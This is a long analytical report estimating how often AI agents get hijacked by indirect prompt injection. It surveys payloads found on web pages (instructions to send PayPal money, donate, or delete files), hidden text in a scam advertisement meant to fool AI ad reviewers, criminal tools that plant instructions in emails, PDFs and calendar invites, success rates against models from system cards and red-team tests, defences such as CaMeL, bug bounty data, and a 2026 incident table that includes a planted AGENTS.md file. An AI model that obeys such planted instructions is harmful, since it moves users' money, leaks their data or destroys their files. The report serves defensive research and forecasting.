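Other security companies have published individual cases, which show what some attackers want but cannot be used to estimate a rate. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pages that Forcepoint found by searching for four familiar phrases. One page contained instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to donate through a payment link, and a third to delete files. Others were much milder, such as a hidden request to credit a blog's author in any summary.

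Sewani concludes that templates shared between sites suggest organised tools rather than isolated experiments, but copying explains them equally well, because a joke that spreads on social media would leave the same pattern. Khodayari and colleagues found heavy reuse among pranksters and publishers too, and their data did not show coordination. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani also writes that every case ends in a real action by an agent, but presents only the text on the pages as evidence, not any agent's response to it.

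*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, provides clearer evidence of criminal intent. In December 2025 the group reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained hidden instructions meant to make AI systems that review advertisements approve the scam. Unit 42 called it the first such case it had observed, and knew of no confirmed success against a working review system. It counted 22 techniques for building or concealing injections in its data. It ranked the severity of attacks by the attacker's intent, because defenders can rarely see which attacks succeed.

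Reports of attempted payment fraud continued in the summer. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. These cases are too few to change the estimate of about one malicious page in a million, but they make it harder to dismiss all web injections as jokes.

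### Email, tickets, code and social media

Crawled pages are a poor sample of what agents read. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling, so it contains no mailboxes, support tickets, internal documents or private code, and little social media. Google has seen prompt injections on social media but left them for a separate study.

Email senders choose their recipients, whereas the owner of a hostile web page has to wait for an agent to visit. A criminal can send the same text to a million inboxes or to the finance department of one company. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one email in 10,000 carried a hostile instruction. An agent that read 100 emails a day would meet nearly four a year, more than the web agent meets while reading ten times as much. The phishing emails that Barracuda analysed show that criminals do use email to send such instructions. Check Point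 Research reported earlier campaigns in which hidden text was meant to get phishing past AI-powered email filters. A message that gets past the filter can then reach an agent that reads the mailbox.

Support tickets are similar, since anyone can usually submit one and the company's agent has to read it. Exposure is harder to predict for coding agents. Strangers can comment on public projects or offer changes to them, but an agent that works only on a company's private code may see almost no outside text. Hostile text that does get into a project can be unusually influential because, as Check Point Research points out, coding agents load certain project files at the start of each session and treat them as instructions.

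Spam filters and moderators lower the rate by removing some hostile content from these channels. Targeting raises it and matters more for harm, because attackers have the most reason to write to agents that can pay invoices or open customer records. A forecast should therefore use a separate encounter rate for each channel. It can start from one malicious page in a million for the web, but it has to allow for rates hundreds of times higher for email and tickets until companies that filter these messages publish counts of confirmed injections.

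### Criminal tools and the cost of an attack

Criminals can now rent software that writes injections. *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by the email security company Proofpoint, describes tools offered on closed criminal forums from about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. Some calendar programs add invitations automatically, so an agent could read one before the user accepts it. Sellers also plan to place instructions in online advertisements. That could bring hostile text to popular sites, where scans have so far found the least.

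*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the tools in August, but it draws on Proofpoint's research and is not separate evidence. Proofpoint considered the methods experimental and had not seen them used regularly or at large scale. Its researchers suspect that criminals have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works well.

Advertisements for injection tools don't prove that the tools work, and buyers could be disappointed, as they were by "dark" chatbots built for crime. According to Check Point Research, the market for those chatbots grew, then shrank as buyers found them technically weak. Most serious criminals went back to mainstream models.

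Other costs are falling too. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers research by the security company Bitsight into an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service. The account's owner pays for whatever the thief does. Check Point Research describes another campaign that collected login details for AI services and other accounts from more than 30,000 files left exposed online. With stolen access, an attacker could test thousands of versions of an injection against a commercial model for almost nothing. That would weaken one of the main reasons injections on the web are so crude.

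Whether an attack is profitable depends on how many agents there are as well as what it costs. Suppose a criminal rents a $150 tool and sends 100,000 emails. Agents with useful access read 1% of the emails, and the attack succeeds in 1% of those cases, resulting in ten hijackings. Ignoring other costs, the criminal breaks even if each hijacking is worth $15. If agents read 4% of the emails instead, the same campaign produces 40 hijackings and breaks even at $3.75 each. More attacks therefore become profitable even with the same tool and models.

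The share of content that contains hostile instructions is likely to rise as people delegate more, and a forecast that holds it constant will be too low. If the number of agents doubles and the hostile share doubles in response, encounters rise fourfold. The rise could also be sudden. Some criminals who send phishing emails in bulk already add hidden instructions to them, and others could do the same at almost no extra cost. Once this becomes profitable, the encounter rate for email could rise within weeks, and scans of public web pages would miss the increase.

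## How often a hostile instruction succeeds

A hostile instruction hijacks an agent only if the agent carries it out. The most robust agents probably carry out well under 1% of the ready-made attacks they encounter. But published attack success rates range from zero to more than 90%, sometimes for the same model, because testers use different attackers, allow different numbers of tries and switch on different safeguards.

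### Why one model has many success rates

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. They come from the Opus 5 system card and the later card for Claude Fable 5.1. System cards are the reports of test results that developers publish with new models.

| Setting | Attacker | Safeguards against injection | Success rate against Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
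| Coding, computer use and other tools, 28 scenarios | Fixed set of 1,130 attacks | None | 0.2% on one try, 2.0% within 15 |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed on an older model | None | 2.1% of tries |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed on an older model | Auto mode | 0% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Attack program trained on older models | None | 2.7% of tries, 27 scenarios |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Stronger attack program | None | 91% of tries, all 40 scenarios |
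| Coding, 40 scenarios | Stronger attack program | Probes | 18% of tries, all 40 scenarios |

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, compiled the fixed set from attacks that had worked on several models in a public competition. A fixed set makes models easy to compare, but a model can do well on known attacks and still be hijacked by new ones. Adaptive attackers refine their text based on a model's responses. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained an attack program called Shade on the 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and then ran it unchanged against newer ones. When the company trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 91%.

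Anthropic regards the stronger program as a stress test, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact task and risks detection with each new try. Some of the replies behind the 91% came from an older model, Opus 4.8, which takes over when Anthropic's filters detect possible cyberattack material, but the program also succeeded against Opus 5. Before Anthropic included these handovers in its tests, the rate for the weaker program was 0.6% instead of 2.7%.

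A reported attack success rate could mean the share of tries that succeed or the share of scenarios with at least one success, and this choice matters as much as the attacker. The weaker program succeeded in 2.7% of tries, but with 200 tries per scenario it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios, or 68%.

Safeguards outside the model also affect how often a hostile instruction succeeds. Anthropic's probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and auto mode combines them with a classifier that can block dangerous actions. A test of the model alone therefore overstates the risk to people who use a well-protected product. Developers who build on the bare model face more risk than a test of the product would show.

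Testers also define success differently. Gray Swan's fixed attacks aim at irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. In the trials on injections found online, any reply that followed the planted text counted as a success, though most of those replies would have been harmless.

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a review of 100 agents, scored how many ways an attacker could reach each agent, how much damage it could do and what defences it had. It found that 11% of agents combined many points of entry with strong defences. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported in its headline that only 11% "survive a single hostile document". That figure has been widely repeated, but it does not measure how often attacks succeed. A well-defended agent with few points of entry would fall outside the 11%, so the figure does not show that a document would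 hijack the other 89%. The review is more useful for ranking agents by risk. It rated coding and computer-use agents as the riskiest because they had the most points of entry, the widest access and the weakest defences.

### Results for recent models

Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, had the lowest attack success rates in an extended version of Gray Swan's fixed test, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15, when the model had no safeguards specific to injection. Most successes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, where the 15-try rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools. The most robust model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 15-try rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison,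 but Gray Swan ran the tests. Other companies' models may have had extra safeguards switched on, which would have lowered their rates.

Fable 5.1 did much worse against the stronger coding attacker, which had a success rate of 57% without probes and 13% with them. Every success in the test without probes came from a request that Anthropic's filters had handed to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. The filters, which are meant to avoid helping hackers, therefore made the product easier to hijack. The zero for direct answers may also overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the filters may have sent the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8.

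OpenAI reports higher success rates for indirect attacks than for direct ones, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time in August 2026. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, two other versions of GPT-5.6. Gray Swan's test ranked the three models in the opposite order. Within 15 tries, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

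*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figure for GPT-6 Sol, which implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. If OpenAI used the same test as in August, the success rate fell by about a quarter from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Google has published less. According to VentureBeat, it reported that Gemini 3 improved on earlier models but gave no absolute rates. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, includes successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor says it knows of no other benchmark that does. The absence of others suggests that the model is robust, but other testers may not have tried to attack it, and PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in presenting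 its attacks as the strongest.

### What public competitions measure

Many of the attacks in these tests come from contests in which members of the public try to hijack agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute in the spring of 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attacks, some of them direct, on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks, or about 3%, made an agent break its rules.

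The 13-model contest that NIST described covered only indirect injection. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts, again about 3%. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude harmful actions that the agent revealed to the user in its reply, because an attack counted as a success only if the reply gave no sign of it.

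A contest's success rate mixes early guesses with polished attacks. Someone who fails 49 times and then succeeds has a 2% success rate, but now has an attack that may work repeatedly. Opus 4.5's contest rate was 0.5%, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% success rate for a single try in a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks. A criminal who buys or copies a finished attack starts with a chance of success closer to 4.7%.

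### Whether models are getting harder to hijack

The best comparison across models is in the Opus 5 system card, which gives results for four Claude models on the same tests. Opus 4.8 is the oldest and Opus 5 the newest. All the figures are for models that reason before acting, without added safeguards.

| Model | Fixed attacks, within 15 tries | Coding, per try | Computer use, per try | Browser, per try |
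|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the attack success rate fell by a factor of about 3 for the fixed attacks and by a factor of 8 to 13 in the other tests. Mythos 5, however, resisted coding attacks well but was almost as easy to hijack in a browser as Opus 4.8. A forecaster who used its coding rate to predict its browser rate would have underestimated the browser rate by a factor of 66.

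These declines probably overstate the progress. Anthropic developed the browser attacks on Opus 4.7, and Gray Swan trained Shade on earlier Claude models, so the attacks were better suited to Opus 4.8 than to its successors. Real attackers can update their methods when a new model comes out.

Success rates are hard to track over longer periods because testers keep replacing the tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attempts on Gray Swan's earlier benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time against that model, compared with about 18% against Opus 4.6. A companion page, *Gray Swan*, says the benchmark's grading contained errors, which Gray Swan and Anthropic corrected, so older published figures may not be comparable. Anthropic then dropped the benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases.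 The replacement has already changed too. When Gray Swan added nine scenarios and hundreds of attacks, and Anthropic began including handovers to older models, the success rate within 15 tries against Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%.

### How repeated tries add up

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

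If a hostile instruction has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). At 0.1% per try the chance is about 10%, and at 3% it is about 95%.

Repeated tries succeed less often than the formula for independent tries implies. For Opus 4.5, the single-try rate of 4.7% would give 38% after ten independent tries and 99% after 100. The Decoder reports actual rates of 33.6% and 63%. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) reports a success rate against Opus 4.6 operating a computer of 17.8% for one try and 78.6% for 200. If the 200 tries had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded.

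The formula fails because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half, the average is still 1% per try. But the chance of success within 100 tries is 43% instead of 63%, and it can never exceed 50% however long the attacker continues. Opus 5's computer-use results had this pattern, with all five successes in 2,800 tries occurring in the same one of the 14 scenarios. If the tries had been independent and equally likely to succeed in every scenario, five successes would have been spread across about four scenarios on average.

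An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the success rate can rise with practice. Most criminals who send hostile emails get little such feedback from the victim's agent, but they can test attacks on their own copy of the same product.

When tries are dependent, hijackings also come in bunches, though their expected number stays the same. Agents that run the same model with similar settings tend to respond similarly to the same text, so one email might hijack almost none of them and the next might hijack thousands. The formula for repeated tries is useful for estimating how likely a particular organisation is to suffer at least one hijacking, rather than how many hijackings to expect.

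### How much human approval helps

An agent that asks before acting gives its user a chance to stop an attack. If it asks before a share *a* of harmful actions, and the user refuses a share *c* of those requests, the success rate falls from *p* to *p* × (1 − *a* × *c*).

Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without asking in more than 40% of sessions, so *a* might be around 60% for them. If they caught half of the harmful requests, approval would cut hijackings by 30%. If they approved out of habit and caught only one in ten, it would cut them by 6%. The weakest part of any forecast is its estimate of *c*, the share of harmful requests that users catch, because the system cards report tests of models and software but not of tired users.

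People are more likely to notice a request that is rare and out of place. If a coding agent asks permission for every command, its user gets used to clicking yes, and a harmful command can look much like the previous 50. Asking only about irreversible actions would interrupt people far less, about eight times per thousand actions at the rate Anthropic found on its API. Google uses rules of this sort in Gmail and its other office products. Gavish lists user confirmation and limits on which tools an agent may use one after another among the fixed defences that Google can change quickly through settings.

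Approval can also fail when the fault lies outside the model. Constantin reports that researchers at Manifold Security found that another browser extension could trigger tasks in Claude for Chrome, and that they rated the flaw high severity even with approvals on and critical with them off.

Software can do some of the checking instead of people. In the browser tests for the Opus 5 card, auto mode cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, which is one success in 1,290 tries. A classifier's accuracy doesn't decline with repetition as a person's can, but it makes the same mistake for every user, so an attack that gets past it once can work widely.

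### Whether the rate can reach zero

Some people at Anthropic think prompt injection is nearly solved in practice. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, as calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* reproduces a longer version of the statement, in which Cherny puts the success rate at "~0" when the model, the probes and auto mode work together. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved injection through the browser, after no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios.

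No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode in 110 browser scenarios, but the real success rate could still be slightly above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of 2.7% of scenarios would still produce a perfect score about one time in 20 (0.973¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The scenarios were not a random sample, because Anthropic developed the attacks on Opus 4.7. The result therefore does not show how well auto mode would resist an attacker who had practised on it.

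The opposite view is that training can make hijackings rarer but cannot rule them out. David C's comparison with SQL injection and OpenAI's doubt that the problem will ever be fully solved both support this view. Past defences have also done much worse against adaptive attackers than their inventors expected. *The attacker moves second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defences. The attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google also found its own basic defences less effective against adaptive attacks, and it now adds protection at every layer, from the model to the surrounding software. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously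 tests Gemini with attacks that adapt to it.

Layers of defense help most when they miss different attacks. If the probes and the action classifier each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both if the misses are independent, but 10% do if they miss the same attacks. In Anthropic's coding tests, the attacks that could deceive Sonnet 5 were apparently also ones that the probes tended to miss. Against the stronger attacker, probes cut the success rate by only 19% for Sonnet 5, from 19.5% to 15.8%, compared with 80% for Opus 5, which was less robust in that test.

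Other designers accept that a model can be deceived and limit what a deceived model can do. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside content and extracts the values the program needs, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every action against security rules.

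In the example of the stranger's email about tax documents, the user asked only for a summary of unread mail. CaMeL's program would therefore contain steps for reading and summarising but none for forwarding files, and the email could not add one even if the second model failed to notice the attack.

CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, while an undefended agent solved 84%. The loss is modest, but AgentDojo's tasks are short and mostly predictable. CaMeL suits work whose steps are clear in advance and is a poor fit for tasks where the agent must read something to find out what to do, such as "deal with whatever the client is asking for". An attacker can still supply a false value, such as a wrong bank account number in an invoice, unless a rule blocks it. Someone has to write those rules, and if they are too strict, the user will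 have to approve actions often.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. David C's argument is about what a model can guarantee, while Cherny's figure describes how well tested attacks worked against a complete product. Designs such as CaMeL can guarantee that certain attacks fail, but people delegate to agents largely to get help with open-ended work, where such guarantees are hardest to give. A forecast should therefore assume a low but nonzero success rate for attacks on the best products.

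The tests suggest, as rough starting values, that a ready-made attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time against a model as robust as Fable 5.1 and about 3% of the time against one like GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who has trained on the exact task succeeds in 13% to 38% of tries against Claude coding agents with probes on. Less robust agents will account for most hijackings. For example, if 90% of encounters involve agents with a 0.1% rate and 10% involve agents with a 3% rate, the average rate is 0.39%, and the weaker tenth accounts for about three-quarters of the hijackings.

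## What bug bounty reports say about growth

Valid reports of prompt injection rose more than sixfold in a year on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for other companies. This doesn't show that hijackings rose sixfold, because the number of reports also depends on how many companies invite them, how well they pay and how many people are looking. Judging by HackerOne's next annual report, either growth in AI reports nearly stopped or the company changed how it counts them.

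### How a report becomes valid

A company that runs a bug bounty publishes its scope (the products outsiders may test), the kinds of flaw it pays for and the rewards. A researcher who finds a flaw sends a report with the steps needed to reproduce it. Staff at the company or the bounty platform repeat those steps and check that the flaw is real, in scope and new. If it is, the report is valid, and the company pays according to severity. Security leaders surveyed for HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* said that checking a critical finding takes 30 hours on average. HackerOne (2026) said in an April press release that about 25% of submissions are confirmed, exploitable findings.

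Researchers normally demonstrate an attack on an agent using their own accounts, so a valid report is evidence of a flaw, not evidence that a criminal has hijacked someone's agent. The same flaw could lead to no hijackings if the company fixes it in time, or to thousands if criminals find it first.

### Two annual reports that don't fit together

HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025. Valid AI reports rose by 210% from the year before, and valid prompt injection reports by 540%. The number of programmes covering AI rose by 270%, to 1,121. The average programme therefore received about 16% fewer AI reports (3.1 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 0.84) but about 73% more prompt injection reports (6.4 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 1.73).

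In the 2026 edition, which covers the following year, valid AI reports are up 222% over two years. If both editions count the same thing, AI reports grew by only about 4% in the second year (3.22 ÷ 3.10 ≈ 1.04). Valid reports of all kinds grew by about 9%, from 84,900 to 92,194, so AI's share would have shrunk slightly while the use of agents grew quickly.

A change in counting is at least as likely. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's CEO, says in Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that the number of programmes with AI in scope doubled in two years. The 2025 edition's figures work out to about 303 programmes in 2024, and doubling that gives 606. If the counting method had stayed the same, nearly half of the 1,121 programmes would have had to drop out by 2026. But the 1,121 also included programmes that had received a valid AI report without listing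 AI in their scope. Sprague's figure probably leaves those out. If so, reports per programme rose by 61% over the two years.

| Comparison | Growth in valid reports | Growth in programmes | Change in reports per programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI reports, 2024 to 2025 | × 3.1 | × 3.7 | −16% |
| Prompt injection, 2024 to 2025 | × 6.4 | × 3.7 | +73% |
| All AI reports, 2024 to 2026 | × 3.22 | × 2 | +61% |

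The categories also changed between editions. The 2025 edition sorted AI reports by a list of ten common risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The 2026 edition highlights system prompt leakage, up 557% in two years, and misinformation, up 455%, neither of which was on that list. If someone tricked a chatbot into revealing its developer's instructions, HackerOne could have counted the report as prompt injection in 2025 and as system prompt leakage in 2026.

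HackerOne's summary of the 2026 edition has no figure for prompt injection. The third category it highlights, improper output handling, rose by 264%. HackerOne doesn't say that it picked the fastest-growing categories, so prompt injection reports may have kept rising. If the three highlighted categories did grow fastest, prompt injection reports grew by less than 264% over two years, so they fell by at least 43% after the sixfold rise. New labels could cause such a fall without any change in the attacks.

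HackerOne published the 540% rise without the number of reports behind it. If that number was small, a few busy researchers could account for the increase.

HackerOne's submission figures are also hard to reconcile with its annual totals. In April 2026 it reported that submissions of all kinds had risen by 76% in a year while the share confirmed as exploitable held steady. Confirmed flaws should then have risen by about 76% too. Even if the surge affected only March to June, it would have raised the annual total by about 25%, but the total rose by only 9%. The 76% may describe a single record month, or many reports may still have been unchecked in June.

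HackerOne also has a commercial interest in these numbers. In March, when HackerOne (2026) launched a paid service for testing prompt injection, its headline applied the 540% figure to "AI vulnerabilities" in general, although the underlying data had ended nine months earlier.

### What changes the count besides danger

Many valid AI reports do not involve hijacking. In the 2025 edition, AI reports rose 210% from 2024. Security issues, such as prompt injection or exposed endpoints, made up 65% of the increase, and safety issues, such as misuse or unreliable output, made up 35%. Even the prompt injection reports include attacks that users type into a chatbot themselves.

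The size of the rewards affects how many flaws people report. HackerOne examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a programme cut its bounties by at least 20%, and compared the 12 weeks before and after each cut. Valid reports fell by 22% on average, and reports of critical flaws fell by half. People had less reason to test the products, which had not become safer. Raising rewards has the opposite effect, and companies raised theirs for AI flaws in 2025.

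More people are also looking for flaws in AI products. The share of HackerOne's surveyed researchers who focus on these products rose from 9% to 19% in a year. Total AI reports tripled, but if the number of such researchers roughly doubled, each one found only about 50% more flaws than the year before.

AI tools let each researcher test more. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes a bounty for flaws in WordPress, the website software. The share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the following spring. Fully automated tools sent HackerOne more than 1,100 reports in its 2025 reporting year, and nearly half were valid, according to Williams's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*. But 78% of the valid ones concerned cross-site scripting, an old and well-understood website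 flaw, so automation may so far have raised the total number of reports more than the number about agents.

Some programmes have received so many reports that they now restrict who may submit them, which lowers the count. The software project Node.js received more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January. It announced in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) that researchers would need a minimum reputation score, and in February it stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from newcomers without a score. In July GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes, as Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

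Duplicates add further uncertainty. Programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so ten people who find the same injection may add only one valid report to the count. But if 50 companies build on the same vulnerable model, each could receive a valid report of the same weakness.

### What AI companies pay for

Some companies don't accept prompt injection as a bug in itself. Google's bounty for AI products excludes it, along with jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, but Google does pay for what an injection can cause. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples that qualify: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Both are hijackings as defined here. A researcher who only made an assistant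 repeat a planted sentence would earn nothing from Google, but might have a valid report elsewhere.

Google's highest base reward is $20,000, for flaws that cause harmful actions in its main products, and it pays up to $15,000 for flaws that allow theft of sensitive data, according to Particle News. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a payment to $30,000. Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws when it announced the programme in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. That is about 0.5% of what HackerOne's programmes paid for all flaws in one year.

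OpenAI pays people who report ways to hijack its browser agent, ChatGPT Agent and similar products, even if the flaw doesn't meet its usual criteria for a security vulnerability. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time. This makes reports easier to check, but it excludes less reliable attacks that could still matter a great deal at scale. If a million agents read an email that hijacks 3% of them, it hijacks 30,000 agents.

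In 2025 Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for AI flaws in some of its business software, and Anthropic offered up to $25,000 through HackerOne for universal jailbreaks, which are not hijackings. Because the two companies rewarded different kinds of flaws, adding up their valid reports would not give a meaningful count of ways to hijack agents.

### Price as a measure of difficulty

The price a company must pay for a working attack can be a better measure of its security than the number of reports it receives. Suppose a company offers $5,000 to anyone who can make its agent send out a test file, and 20 people succeed within a month. The company fixes the flaws, and a year later nobody succeeds until the offer reaches $50,000. Attacks have become roughly ten times as expensive to find. The number of reports could stay the same, though, because the larger reward might attract enough new researchers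 to produce 20 reports again.

Forecasters can also compare a price with what criminals stand to gain. An attack that costs $50,000 to develop is not worth using against one person's holiday bookings, but may be worth using against a company's payment system. Because attacks can be reused, the comparison has to use the cost per hijacking, which is 20 cents for a $20,000 attack that works on 100,000 agents.

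Companies set their maximum rewards according to their budgets and the harm they fear, so OpenAI's lower maximum doesn't show that its agents are easier to hijack than Google's. To measure difficulty, a company would have to keep the task and rules fixed, raise the reward until someone succeeded, and publish the result. Even then, that reward would reflect only what researchers would accept, and some attackers might sell their attacks to criminals for more.

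Total rewards for valid AI reports rose by 339% in the 2025 edition of HackerOne's report, a factor of 4.39, while the number of reports rose by a factor of 3.1. The average payment per AI report therefore rose by roughly 42%, compared with 4% for bounties in general. AI flaws may have become harder to find, or more of them may have been severe. Experts on a panel described in HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* took the higher payments as a sign that companies valued the research more.

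Prices for routine flaws, by contrast, may be falling. Sprague expects companies to pay less for them as automated tools make them easier to find, which is consistent with the price argument. But Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that prices no longer balance this market, because programmes cannot quickly add people to check reports. The software project cURL and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking submissions altogether, and a programme that closes because its staff are overwhelmed leaves no price to observe.

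### The growing backlog

Companies are finding flaws faster than they fix them. The number of valid reports still open on HackerOne rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though the average time to fix a flaw fell from 135 days to 62. The backlog can grow while the average falls because more reports are arriving and the average includes only fixed flaws. A company that fixes 30 easy flaws in ten days each and leaves 70 hard ones open has an average of ten days.

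Other data suggest that many flaws do stay open for a long time. At 1,293 firms studied by the security company Detectify, between 86% and 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Some flaws disappear from the records without a fix. In a survey of 214 experts, nearly half of large enterprises closed or shelved findings that nobody had verified (Zorz, 2026, *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings they haven't confirmed*).

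Delays in fixing flaws matter because an attack can keep working until someone blocks it. If criminals use a flaw to hijack ten agents a day, they hijack 620 in 62 days and 1,350 in 135 days. But these backlog figures cover all kinds of software flaws, and flaws in agents may take more or less time to fix. A vendor can update a hosted model for every customer at once, without waiting for each company to install a patch. But blocking one injection seldom removes the underlying weakness, so an attack marked as fixed may work again with different wording.

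### Using bounty data in a forecast

A forecaster should not use the 540% increase as the growth rate of hijackings. Part of it came from companies adding AI products to their programmes, and the estimate of how many agents are running already accounts for that. Growth in all valid AI reports is not a usable rate either, because it differs too much between the two editions. More reports may lead to fewer hijackings, if companies fix the flaws before criminals find them.

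Bounty reports support assuming a success rate above zero, because researchers keep finding exploitable flaws in released AI products. The backlog gives a rough idea of how long an attack might keep working. Two months is a reasonable starting value for flaws that each company has to fix on its own.

Better data would not be hard to collect. HackerOne could publish the number of valid indirect injection reports each year, using a consistent definition, alongside the number of programmes with agents in scope. AI companies could offer a standing reward for one fixed hijacking task and report how long it takes someone to claim it on each new model. If a $20,000 reward went unclaimed for a week on one model and for three months on the next, with as many people trying, hijacking would probably have become harder, even if the total number of reports had risen.

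## Recorded attacks on agents, and what incident trackers miss

Public records contain only a handful of confirmed hijackings, in which an outsider redirected someone's agent. In the best-documented attacks of 2026, criminals mostly used the popularity of agents to spread ordinary malware, or used other people's AI models as free computing power. The confirmed hijackings are too few to measure growth, and many others probably go unrecorded.

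### Five attacks from 2026

| Attack | Way in | Number affected | Time to discovery | Reported loss | Did an outsider redirect an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, February | Stolen publishing token | About 4,000 downloads | About 8 hours | None | Probably one, at Cline itself |
| ClawHavoc, January to February | Malicious add-ons in a marketplace | 341 add-ons, later 824; victims unknown | Under a week | Unknown | Unclear, because people often ran the malware themselves |
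| SANDWORM_MODE, February | Look-alike software packages | 19 packages; victims unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not established, though the malware changed agents' settings |
| AGENTS.md file, October | Planted instruction file | One machine | During the session; age of the file unknown | None | Yes, but monitoring software stopped the action |
| Cryptomining agent, summer | Exposed model servers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No, the agent belonged to the attackers |

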